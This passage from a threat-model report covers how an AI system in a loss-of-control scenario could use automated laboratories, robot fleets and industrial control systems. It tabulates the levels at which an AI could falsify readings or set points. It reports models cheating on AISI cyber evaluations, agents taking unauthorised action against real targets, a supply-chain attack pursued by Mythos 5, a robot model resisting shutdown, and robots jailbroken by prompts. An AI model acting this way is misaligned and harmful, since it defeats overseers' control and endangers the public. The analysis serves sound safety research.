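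Simulated laboratories leave out the last stage, in which a protocol is run with real materials. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) reports that its agent produced a working protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time in three simulated laboratories. In Ginkgo's physical laboratory, ingredients came out of solution and some liquids were hard to dispense accurately, so copies of the same mixture in the first round often gave very different results.

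### What a laboratory gives a model that text cannot

A language model without a laboratory can write a plausible recipe, but it can't find out whether it works unless somebody tries it. GPT-5 designed its first mixtures from what it had learned in training. Yunxin Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American that both teams were somewhat surprised when those mixtures made any protein at all. GPT-5 then used the measurements to choose which ideas to keep. The measurements also revealed effects that are difficult to predict from the literature, such as how poorly a mixture that works in a tube may perform in a shallow well with less oxygen.

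Measurements from automated laboratories still need interpretation. Researchers at the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in California, reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, which led to a correction. An AI system that misreads its instruments can repeat the mistake thousands of times before anyone checks.

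A laboratory also provides hands-on skill. Much of what an experienced worker knows is tacit, meaning that the worker learned it by practice and could not write all of it down. The worker may notice that a solution looks slightly cloudy, or know how fast to draw up a thick liquid. Lack of this knowledge has long kept people from performing experiments they have only read about. A robot that dispenses the same volume every time reduces the need for this knowledge.

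Other people still have to supply some of the skill, however. GPT-5 noticed in the data that copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, and complained about this in its notebook entries, but fixing the problem took people with experience of the materials. Ginkgo's staff tested the ingredients by hand, diluted some and replaced others, after which the typical variation fell to 17%. Turner observes that AutoDNA also relies on human expertise, even when the person who requests an experiment has none.

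In a threat model, starting with access to such a laboratory matters because it provides rounds of measurement that a system would otherwise have to do without or obtain elsewhere. GPT-5's last three rounds took two months, or nearly three weeks each, although a plate incubates for less than a day. At this pace, a plan that needed six rounds would take about four months even with a laboratory available on the first day. If a system without access could open an account somewhere in two weeks, starting with access would be a shortcut that reduced the plan's length by little more than a tenth.

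### Limits on what the laboratory can do

A system with a laboratory account can do only what the equipment and its software allow. AutoLabs works with one type of robot. AutoDNA handles DNA and RNA, and its demonstrations included no work with cells or animals. GPT-5 could vary the contents of a well but could not write a new workflow for Ginkgo's machines. OpenAI and Ginkgo chose this restriction so that GPT-5 would work on the biology instead of debugging robots. It also limited designs to using the machines in ways that Ginkgo's staff had programmed.

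A standard interface such as the Model Hardware Standard could loosen this limit, depending on which functions developers include. *PUDA* (2026) describes a system in which agents choose the next experiment but can access the hardware only through human-reviewed drivers. The system keeps a permanent record of every command.

Supplies are a separate constraint. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new ingredients, including enzymes, but the team left out most of the enzymes because it could not buy them. Staff at Ginkgo also grew the bacteria for the extract, and an outside company produced the DNA template in bulk. According to Smith and colleagues, ingredients and disposable materials cost more than staff in a laboratory like this, so a system that runs thousands of tests also needs a budget. "Ordering goods and hiring people" covers whether an AI system could buy materials for itself.

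Experiments will still take time even if models get faster. The protein mixtures needed about 20 hours to react, and up to 30 when the laboratory was busy and plates had to queue. Living cells also take time to grow. More instruments would let a system test more mixtures at once, but the first round's reactions would still have to finish before the system could use their results in the second.

The list of contributions in Smith and colleagues also names eight staff who prepared, loaded and unloaded materials or did the manual experiments, and six who monitored the laboratory remotely. Jason Kelly and Reshma Shetty, two of Ginkgo's founders, stressed in Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that people must still provide the right questions and constraints. OpenAI lists the need for human oversight of reagent handling and protocol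 improvements as a limitation of the work.

Finally, a facility can check who its customers are and what experiments they want to run. A request can pass either check and fail the other. For example, a customer confirmed to belong to a real institution may still request an unacceptable experiment.

### Misuse by a person and action by the AI

Automated laboratories worry biosecurity specialists because people requesting experiments need less hands-on skill. Turner argues that this could broaden access to useful research but also lower the barriers to work that poses biological risks. OpenAI acknowledges that its results may have implications for biosecurity, and says it assesses and mitigates them under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models.

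The reply is that the demonstrations were benign and narrow. Making a harmless glowing protein more cheaply, or storing a sentence in DNA, does not show that the same equipment could do something dangerous. Turner also says that the AutoDNA paper does not establish that novices can perform dangerous biological work, and does not measure how much help they would get. *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* warns that exaggerating the risk could alienate allies whom biosecurity needs.

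The reply is right about what the experiments showed, but the size of the risk remains unknown because a test of experts using a complete laboratory doesn't show what a novice could do with one. Turner wants evaluations of the whole system, including whether its screening identifies risky or prohibited experiments before they run. The agents must be able to act in these evaluations, because asking a model questions can't show whether the screening works.

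Most of the existing checks address operational safety rather than biosecurity. AutoDNA runs its code in a simulation first, which can catch an attempt to measure a sample before it is in the instrument. But a harmful experiment may also be executable, as the plate of sugar was. James Zou, who draws this distinction in a commentary for Nature that Turner quotes, recommends screening proposed experiments before anyone conducts them. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, agrees that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with steps that require a person's authorisation and a way to pause experiments in progress.

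The concern so far has been misuse, in which a person has a harmful aim and the model and laboratory supply the skill. In a loss of control scenario, the AI system itself pursues something its users did not ask for, perhaps through the account of a researcher who has done nothing wrong. Checking the researcher's identity would then reveal little, so it matters more to examine the experiment and record who or what requested it.

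The laboratory also makes a different contribution in each case. A person who lacks skill still has hands, and could train or recruit someone who already has the skill. A model may know the literature better than most specialists, but it depends on machines or people for every physical step. (Some writers think that a few helpers with a laboratory would be enough, a claim that belongs to "The case that digital access is enough, and the replies".)

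None of the three projects tested whether a model would use a laboratory for an aim of its own. The closest they came was observing ordinary errors in which a model departed from a constraint in pursuit of the task. GPT-5 tried to override the required buffer volume, and the reasoning models in AutoLabs kept adding unnecessary water steps after being instructed not to. Neither error is evidence of a hidden aim. Ginkgo's team responded to the GPT-5 error by changing the software that checks the designs.

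A system that pursued its own aim through a laboratory like Ginkgo's would repeatedly need staff to load materials, and they could end the work by refusing. But they would need a reason to refuse, and a technician who loads standard ingredients may not know what the robots will make from them unless somebody who understands the design has read it first. Chen's authorisation step would require that review before the robots start.

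## Robots that move and handle objects

The staff who loaded Ginkgo's machines fetched materials, recognised them and put them in the right place, which the machines could not do themselves. A robot could take over some of that work. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, uses a standard definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". A plate reader, by contrast, only measures the samples that somebody puts inside it.

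A robot can let an AI system move objects from place to place, such as a tube to a centrifuge, without a person carrying them. It can also let the system handle varied objects, such as bottles, cables and door handles, and apply enough force to lift a crate or hold a door shut. Most robots can do only some of these things.

| Type | Moves between places | Handles varied objects | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
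| Factory arm | Rarely | Yes, with a suitable gripper and program | High |
| Driverless car or lorry | Yes, on roads | No | Very high |
| Drone | Yes | Rarely | Low, unless the drone is large |
| Humanoid | Yes | Yes, but unreliably | Roughly that of a person, or less |

### Two ways to give a model a body

In one common design, a language model that can interpret images plans the work, while separate motion software moves the joints and keeps the robot balanced. *HITCH* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid of this kind. The model receives a camera image and issues a command, the motion software executes it, and the model receives a new image before choosing the next command. The model runs the slow loop and the motion software runs the fast one, as in the heated flask example, but here they control a robot's body instead of a hotplate.

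Each look takes time, and the two benchmarks in *HITCH* set their time limits for robots that act at high frequency. The researchers therefore allowed their robot longer, 45 seconds on one and 60 on the other. The model can also plan only from what the camera shows. In one task, the robot started right beside a low table, and the box it had to pick up was at the near edge, below the camera's view. The robot took longer than in a version where it started further away.

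This design can fail even when both parts work as intended. The model may misjudge a distance and command a movement that the motion software carries out correctly, as when the robot in Project Fetch walked towards the other team's table. The motion software keeps the robot upright but has no information about the purpose of the walk. An advantage of this design is that a person or program can check each command before the robot moves.

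The main alternative is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a single model that turns images and an instruction directly into movement. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) tested several VLAs in simulation. Each model received an instruction, colour images and the state of the robot's body, and produced a batch of steps, each consisting of 12 numbers. The robot executed the batch before the model received new images and produced the next one.

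Sending steps in batches lets a slow model control a fast robot, but the robot acts on old images until the batch ends. If a child runs in front of it halfway through, the robot continues with steps planned for an empty floor, and only a separate sensor or a person can stop it in time.

VLAs learn largely from demonstrations. One of the models in the navigation study, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, had trained on 100 human demonstrations for each of 300 tasks and on synthetic demonstrations of 60 simpler tasks. Such a model may fail in a room unlike those in its training data. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists the camera's position, the wording of the instruction and the height of the table among the factors that vary in ordinary settings, where general-purpose models still struggle. The output is also hard to oversee, because a person can't tell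 from 12 numbers whether an arm is reaching for a mug or for somebody's hand.

Developers also combine the designs. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, lets a person coach its VLA through a new task one instruction at a time. The company can then train a planning model on those sessions to do the task without the coach, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

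The AI system in a loss-of-control scenario could therefore move a robot arm through a separate model. A language model could use a VLA as a tool, much as it uses a web browser, and instruct it to pick up a cable. The language model could then carry out only the physical tasks that the VLA could perform, however good its own plans were.

### How many robots there are

Factory arms are the best established type. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements at one station, often behind a fence, so an intruder who took control of one could damage anything within its reach but could not move it elsewhere.

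Service robots for professional use are a separate category. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 of them in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles on public roads without supervision by October 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Drones spray crops and deliver packages.

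Humanoids are much rarer, and their number depends on the definition. The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the federation's count of 7,000 sales in 2025. The federation counted only robots that looked human-like, with or without legs, and operated autonomously in places designed for people. It excluded consumer and military models. International Business Times Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 13,317 for the same year.

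Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at over 22,000. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese report on the firm's later figures, adds another 16,000 for the third quarter.

Few of these humanoids do industrial work. Counterpoint Research found that in the first half of the year, over 60% went into entertainment, research or producing training data, while 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics. Those last two shares amount to about 4,000 robots worldwide. Most third-quarter growth came from robots that serve or guide visitors in places such as theme parks and shops, while factory and warehouse projects were still trials.

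Tesla started making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in October 2026, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027. But the company has pushed customer deliveries back to late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributes the delay to the hands, durability and AI. The hands are a serious obstacle because a humanoid that can't grip things reliably has little advantage over a machine on wheels.

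### How well they do unfamiliar work

In 2026, a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, points out that the robot followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it. Household chores require far less athleticism, but they are harder in another way because the objects and their positions vary from home to home.

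In September 2026, the robotics company Figure published a test in which its humanoids had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* explains that Figure collected no data in these homes beforehand and used one fixed version of its model for each task. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A model with the same task training, but without earlier training on Figure's dataset of human behaviour, did so in only 9%.

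This is a large improvement, but 56% is still low for a plan with several steps. If a plan required five such tasks in a row, with independent attempts and no retries, it would succeed about 6% of the time. At 95% per task, it would succeed about 77% of the time. A robot can often try again after dropping a towel, but it may not be able to if the plan depends on nobody noticing.

Results with robot arms vary just as widely. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a VLA that can sometimes recombine learned skills to do tasks absent from its training data. The model folded T-shirts on a two-armed industrial robot with an 80% success rate, although the company had no folding data for that robot. The Decoder reports that this matched the success rate of experienced operators controlling the same robot remotely and trying the task on it for the first time.

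An older model from the company, π0.5, completed 13.5% of the complex tasks in *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark that runs in simulation. It earned nearly half of the available partial credit, so it often got partway through a task and then failed. The gap between 13.5% and 80% doesn't measure progress from one model to the next, because the tasks differed and only one test used a physical robot.

Many robot tests are also small. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* reports that typical evaluations use fewer than 15 trials. Even with 15 trials, a robot that succeeded in 12 (80%) could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

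The longest runs come from jobs that stay the same. At a BMW plant in 2025, an earlier Figure robot positioned more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. It worked for about 1,250 hours over ten months, averaging roughly four hours a day. BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's wireless coverage. From June 23 to 28, 2026, eight robots from the Chinese company AgiBot loaded and moved products in a tablet factory without a break, according to the company's account in *İnsansı robotlarda yeni dönem başlıyor!* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. Neither job required the robots to work for days in an unfamiliar place.

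People often help remotely when a robot gets stuck. Owners of 1X's home robot NEO can schedule a human expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks remotely. One customer quoted by Physical Intelligence reports better success rates with each new model but still has a remote team that intervenes. These helpers might notice a robot doing something odd, but anyone else who gains control of their connection, including an AI system, can also use it to access the robot.

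### RAND's argument about fleets

A single robot can do only limited harm before somebody stops it. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about many robots turning dangerous at the same time.

They expect the number of robots in homes, streets and businesses to grow until it far exceeds the US government's civilian and military workforce. Many of these robots may share a software vulnerability. An attacker who exploited it, or who controlled a software update, could send malicious instructions to all the affected robots. If the robots had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, they could carry out those instructions without detailed direction. The attacker might be a hostile state, an organised group or an AI system acting against its developers' intentions.

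In the most detailed scenario, robots, vehicles and drones attack fuel storage around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the roads and railways. Repairs could be slow because robots might already have replaced many of the people trained to do them.

Vermeer and colleagues describe a possibility without estimating its probability, and they accept that the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most contexts. Their worst case requires robots with high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model. But their total for robots includes mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones, few of which have hands. For now, far fewer machines therefore fit the worst case than the "millions" in the paper's summary.

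The fleet argument depends on how many robots one flaw can affect. AgiBot had the largest share of humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026, at 28.8%, so a flaw found only in its software would have affected at most that share of the quarter's robots. The top five makers together had 85%, and they might share components, in which case one flaw could affect robots from several makers.

Cloud services could create more of this sharing. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that runs its models for other firms' robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The company can update the underlying models rapidly, which is close to the single update that worries RAND, but each customer fine-tunes a model for its own machines and tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* explains that robot models are harder to offer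 as a cloud service than language models, partly because robots' tasks are more diverse.

An attacker who wanted robots with wheels, legs and different grippers to work together would face the same difficulty. Making them all stop or move at random is much easier, and could be dangerous in traffic. The T-shirt result also suggests that differences between robots will offer less protection as models get better at controlling unfamiliar bodies.

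**Batteries and repair.** Boston Dynamics' Atlas and 1X's NEO run for about four hours on a charge, according to International Business Times Australia. That is long enough for a ten-minute attack, but to hold a building for a week, hijacked robots would need working chargers and a power supply that people had not cut off. They would also need spare parts and something able to install them. Tesla is still trying to make Optimus run for long periods without frequent repairs.

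**Stop switches.** A person standing next to a robot can press its emergency stop, if it has one and the person can reach it safely. No one person could do this for 10,000 robots, but the robots would be in different places, and people near each one might be able to stop it. Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots also have a wireless shutdown mode, which would stop many of them quickly. An attacker might be able to block that signal, or use it to shut down robots that hospitals or warehouses depend on. A switch that physically cuts power to the motors avoids both problems but stops only one robot at a time.

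**Network isolation.** RAND's paper also suggests that robots should receive updates only while plugged in at authorised charging stations. This would prevent someone from hijacking a delivery robot by wireless update during its round. It would not stop a malicious update from the manufacturer's compromised server, but the update would spread more slowly, and people might notice the first affected robots before the rest had plugged in.

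A robot is harder to isolate when its model runs in the cloud, because it needs a connection to work. But a provider that still controls the cloud service can stop every robot that depends on it by switching the service off. A robot with its own powerful computer could keep running, so Vermeer and colleagues would give robots only as much computing power as their tasks require.

These obstacles make a long occupation by hijacked humanoids implausible with the robots of late 2026. They offer less protection against a brief attack with cars or drones, which don't need hands to be useful to an attacker. Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to rise steeply, to 1.2 million by 2030, The Business Times reports.

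The fleet argument is also more about access an AI system gains for itself than access it is given. According to RAND, a system that began with only an internet connection could break into robots that other people had bought. Having many poorly secured robots in use would therefore make even a purely digital starting position more dangerous. A system that already ran a company's fleet could skip the intrusion.

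### Whether a model's safeguards hold in a robot

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Barez and colleagues tested several robots controlled by such models, using only text prompts, to see whether the refusals still worked. The models refused openly malicious commands, such as an order to hit somebody, but other prompts led the robots to act dangerously. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as places to put an explosive device.

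Barez does not give success rates in this account, so the results show that the safeguards can fail but not how often. Barez also argues that refusals designed for chatbots suit robots poorly. A chatbot can refuse to give a bomb recipe to anyone who asks, but a robot tilting a kettle makes the same movement whether the water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand, so it has to judge the surroundings as well as the request.

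These tests concerned misuse, in which a person makes a harmful request that the model can refuse. A model pursuing its own aim would have no such request to refuse. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2026 that a language model controlling a robot sometimes acted to prevent people from shutting it down.

Barez recommends safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These interlocks would help against both misuse and a model with its own aim, as long as the model has no access to the computer that sets the zones.

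### Which outcomes need a robot

An AI system would need a robot for physical coercion only if no person would help. It could threaten somebody by message, or pay a person to carry out the threat. Robots would let it use force without human accomplices, who might refuse, demand more money or go to the police. It could already injure people with a hijacked car, but restraining someone or searching a building would take far more dexterity than most robots have.

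Guarding the AI system's hardware is the best candidate for a distinct pathway, because a robot can obstruct a technician on the way to the server room only if it is already nearby. But the system may be able to delay the technician in other ways, such as by locking an electronic door. It would also have less reason to defend the room if it had copies in other data centres.

An AI system's hardware needs physical repairs, but human technicians can do them as long as they keep coming to work. They would probably replace a failed power supply without asking what the computer was doing. Robots become essential if people refuse to maintain the hardware or are no longer alive to do it. "Whether an AI system could keep running without human labour" considers how many robots the maintenance would require.

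An AI system does not need a robot to copy itself to other computers, steal money or deceive people. Making a pathogen would require laboratory work, but a person or a fixed set of instruments could do it. The system also would not need a robot to damage a power station or a water plant if it could reach the controls, because the pumps, valves and switches are already in place.

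## Industrial control systems

An industrial control system is the set of computers, controllers and sensors that runs a plant, grid, pipeline or factory. Whoever controls one can move far more water, fuel or electricity than a robot could. Engineers call these systems operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) in a company's offices.

### From the thermometer to the operator's screen

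A loop of water that cools a room full of computers is a simple example of an industrial control system. A thermometer measures the water temperature, and a pump moves the water. A programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small, rugged computer, reads the thermometer many times a second and changes the pump's speed to keep the water at a chosen temperature, such as 20 °C, called the set point.

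A supervisory system above the PLC collects readings from many controllers, sounds alarms and displays the plant on a screen. An operator can use it to change the set point but normally leaves the pump's speed to the PLC. A separate safety system, with its own thermometer and switch, cuts the power to the computers if the air in the room reaches 35 °C.

An AI system could interfere at several of these levels:

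| Level | What the AI system could change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's screen | The readings and alarms | Staff see 20 °C while the water is at 28 °C |
| Supervisory system | The set point | The PLC keeps the water at 28 °C |
| PLC | The control program | The pump stops although the thermometer shows that the water is warming |
| Safety switch | Nothing, if the switch has no network connection | The power goes off at 35 °C |

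The safety switch is an interlock that protects the computers from overheating in every row, but it can't keep them running. The AI system could stop them by warming the room until the interlock shut them down. A plant with good interlocks is therefore hard to wreck but may still be easy to stop. Interlocks also don't prevent poor conditions that fall short of their limits. For example, a room held at 33 °C for months would wear out its equipment sooner without tripping the switch.

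Safety systems are less dependable when they are connected to a network. In 2017, intruders installed malware known as Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as they should, but the intruders had reached the equipment that was supposed to work whatever happened to the plant's other systems.

An overheated room also doesn't show that an AI system meant any harm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes four ways a control loop can go wrong. In the cooling loop, the controller might slow the pump despite an accurate temperature reading, or because a faulty thermometer reads too low. It might also send the right command to a jammed pump, or the pump might respond correctly while a blocked pipe keeps the water from flowing. Investigators would have to rule out the last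 three, which are ordinary faults, before attributing the overheating to the controller's decision.

These four cases come from a method that safety engineers used long before they applied it to AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that the method treats safety as keeping a system within set constraints, so an accident can happen even though every component works as designed. For example, an AI supervisor trained to save energy might run the pump as slowly as its limits allow and leave no margin for a hot afternoon.

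### Advice, supervision and direct control

How much an AI system can do in a plant depends on whether it advises the operators, supervises the controllers or replaces them.

The electricity industry commonly uses AI for advice. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output that feed into tools for planning and operating the grid. The operator still decides, but bad advice can lead to a bad decision. An article in RTO Insider, a trade publication on electricity markets, argues that a model that is right nine times out of ten would be an unacceptable risk if it advised control-room staff while they were switching lines. With a much better model, operators may stop checking the advice after seeing it be right a thousand times.

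With supervisory control, the AI system changes set points itself, within limits, and the ordinary controllers carry out the changes. Google's data centres are the best-known early case. In 2016, the company had an AI system recommend cooling settings, which operators reviewed and entered. In 2018, Google DeepMind announced that the system now applied its own settings. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the one that would save the most energy without breaking the operators' safety constraints. It discarded actions it had low confidence in. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen settings again before applying them.

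Operators could exit AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% when the system started. The company deliberately kept the limits narrow, giving up some savings for reliability. To misuse this system, someone would have needed to defeat the local checks as well as the AI.

Direct control puts the AI system in the place of the controller. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR used a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error, to operate valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The plant's owner adopted it permanently the following year. In 2025, Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco announced that several reinforcement-learning agents were controlling part of a large gas plant. These are specialised programs, each trained on one process, largely in simulation.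 They can't read email or write code, so they are unlikely to form a plan that extends beyond that process. A general-purpose model given control of the same valves would have the same physical affordance but could use it for many more purposes.

Rules slow this down in some industries. North American grid companies must follow the CIP security standards for systems that monitor or control the high-voltage grid. Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* reports a discussion among grid security specialists about how, rather than whether, to expand these standards to allow AI in those systems.

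In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies advise plant owners to understand the risks that AI adds, use it only where the benefits justify those risks, assign responsibility for it, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions. They also recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI system without giving the system a standing connection back in, so owners can use forecasts from a model that has no control over the plant.

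The guidance is written for individual owners, but some problems appear only when many owners use AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, modelled an electricity grid whose participants each pursue their own interests. They found that AI could make the grid less efficient if enough participants used it, nothing constrained their actions, and clearly inefficient decisions were possible. This result is theoretical and doesn't predict blackouts, but it supports limits like DeepMind's even where no individual AI system is faulty.

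### Breaking into a plant

Barrett and colleagues also consider an AI system that spreads into critical systems, such as power grids, in pursuit of its own goals. The AI system would have to gain this access rather than start with it, and human intruders have shown that gaining it is possible.

Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet used the plant's own motors to do the damage, but its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, needed detailed knowledge of that plant.

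On 23 December 2015, intruders switched off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Investigators found that the intruders had been in the companies' computer networks for at least six months. Staff drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their grids manually for months afterwards.

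Stuxnet broke machines, while the intruders in Ukraine mostly caused disruptions that people could reverse. Reversible disruptions are easier to cause because they require less knowledge of what makes a particular machine fail.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) identifies lack of know-how as the main barrier to such attacks. It reports that since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is affiliated with Iran has been getting into controllers at American water, energy and government sites. The intruders copied project files and altered the data on operators' displays, so a lack of access was evidently not what kept them from doing worse. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes a failed attempt by pro-Russian hackers to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden in spring 2025.

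AI could weaken this barrier, because a language model may already contain a great deal of knowledge about pumps, turbines and control programs. The security company Kaspersky worries that industrial firms are also putting their own engineering problems into public models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates there. That depends partly on whether the providers train on those conversations. General knowledge is still less useful than drawings of the specific plant, which an intruder would have to find.

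### Tests on a simulated industrial network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far models get in an attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a simulated network with a seven-step attack that the model must carry out in order. AISI calls the simulation Cooling Tower. The results changed quickly in 2026:

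| Model | Result on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|
| Most recent of seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026 | 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, 3 at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version (April 2026) | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

The early failures provide little evidence of how well the models can handle the industrial part of the task. AISI noted that the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the simulation's office IT, before it reached the controls, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 did too. The newer version of Mythos Preview got through both parts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

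Because the model made only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network was small and undefended, and AISI gave the models their initial access. A real intruder has to get in, avoid being noticed and cope with equipment that may be decades old. However, AISI found that models kept improving as it gave them more computing time, up to the limit of its tests, so the model might do better with even more time.

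AISI had not announced a newer score on this network on its blog by 25 November 2026, but models have improved since May. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. These models are unlikely to do worse than Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower.

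Well-defended plants may still be out of reach. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Plants vary enormously in how well they are defended. A nuclear power station may have no connection that lets outsiders reach its controls, while the controllers that the Iran-linked group got into were open to the internet.

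Two further issues make these scores harder to interpret. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model that completed a test may not have done the work as intended. AISI also disclosed that, during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, it published an examination of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (compromising software or services that others rely on).

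The incident is in some ways more informative about loss of control than the Cooling Tower scores, which measure only whether a model can attack a plant when told to. It shows that a model may target outside systems without being told to. However, AISI's summaries of the incident don't mention industrial equipment, and overstepping during a hacking exercise still falls short of seeking out a power station for the model's own purposes.

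### Disruption and recovery

An AI system in control of a plant could stop it, damage it or run it badly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) warns that critical failures of advanced AI could disrupt essential services widely and make other weaknesses worse. An AI would not need to be superintelligent to disrupt infrastructure, since human intruders have already caused blackouts. *Not Just Superintelligence* (Kalra and Boudreaux, 2025) argues more generally that AI well short of superintelligence would bring many serious risks of its own.

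Much of the concern is about cascades, in which one failure causes others. Water pumps, phone masts and petrol stations all need electricity, and the people who repair the grid need phones and fuel. *SoK (2026)*, a review of AI-related risks to critical infrastructure, sets out questions that researchers would have to answer to judge this danger, including how failures spread from energy to other sectors, how fast they spread, and under what conditions AI amplifies them instead of damping them.

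The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 gives an idea of how fast a power grid can fail, although neither AI nor an attack caused it. After a rise in voltage, generators disconnected one after another, and within seconds almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. No operator could have intervened in time. Spain's main employers' association put the cost at about €1.6 billion, which is above the $1.4 billion limit for a deviation on Apollo's scale. The blackout was far milder in its persistence, because the grid companies had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning.

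Recovery would be harder if an AI system were still in the controls and kept undoing the engineers' work. Engineers could disconnect the controllers from the network and operate the equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian companies did, but this requires manual switches and enough staff who know how to use them. A plant that has replaced its operators with automation may no longer have either. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) recommends investing in such "analogue redundancy" to limit the damage a rogue AI agent could do.

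Broken equipment is a more serious problem than open switches. Large transformers are often built to order, and a replacement can take more than a year to arrive. If an AI system destroyed many of them at once, manual operation would not restore the supply, because the transformers themselves would no longer work. Interlocks matter most here. Protective relays disconnect a transformer when the current or voltage goes beyond safe limits, which usually causes an outage but saves the transformer from destruction.

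*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants had to respond to an insurgency of AI-controlled robots. They prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan, and stressed the need to develop these before a crisis began.

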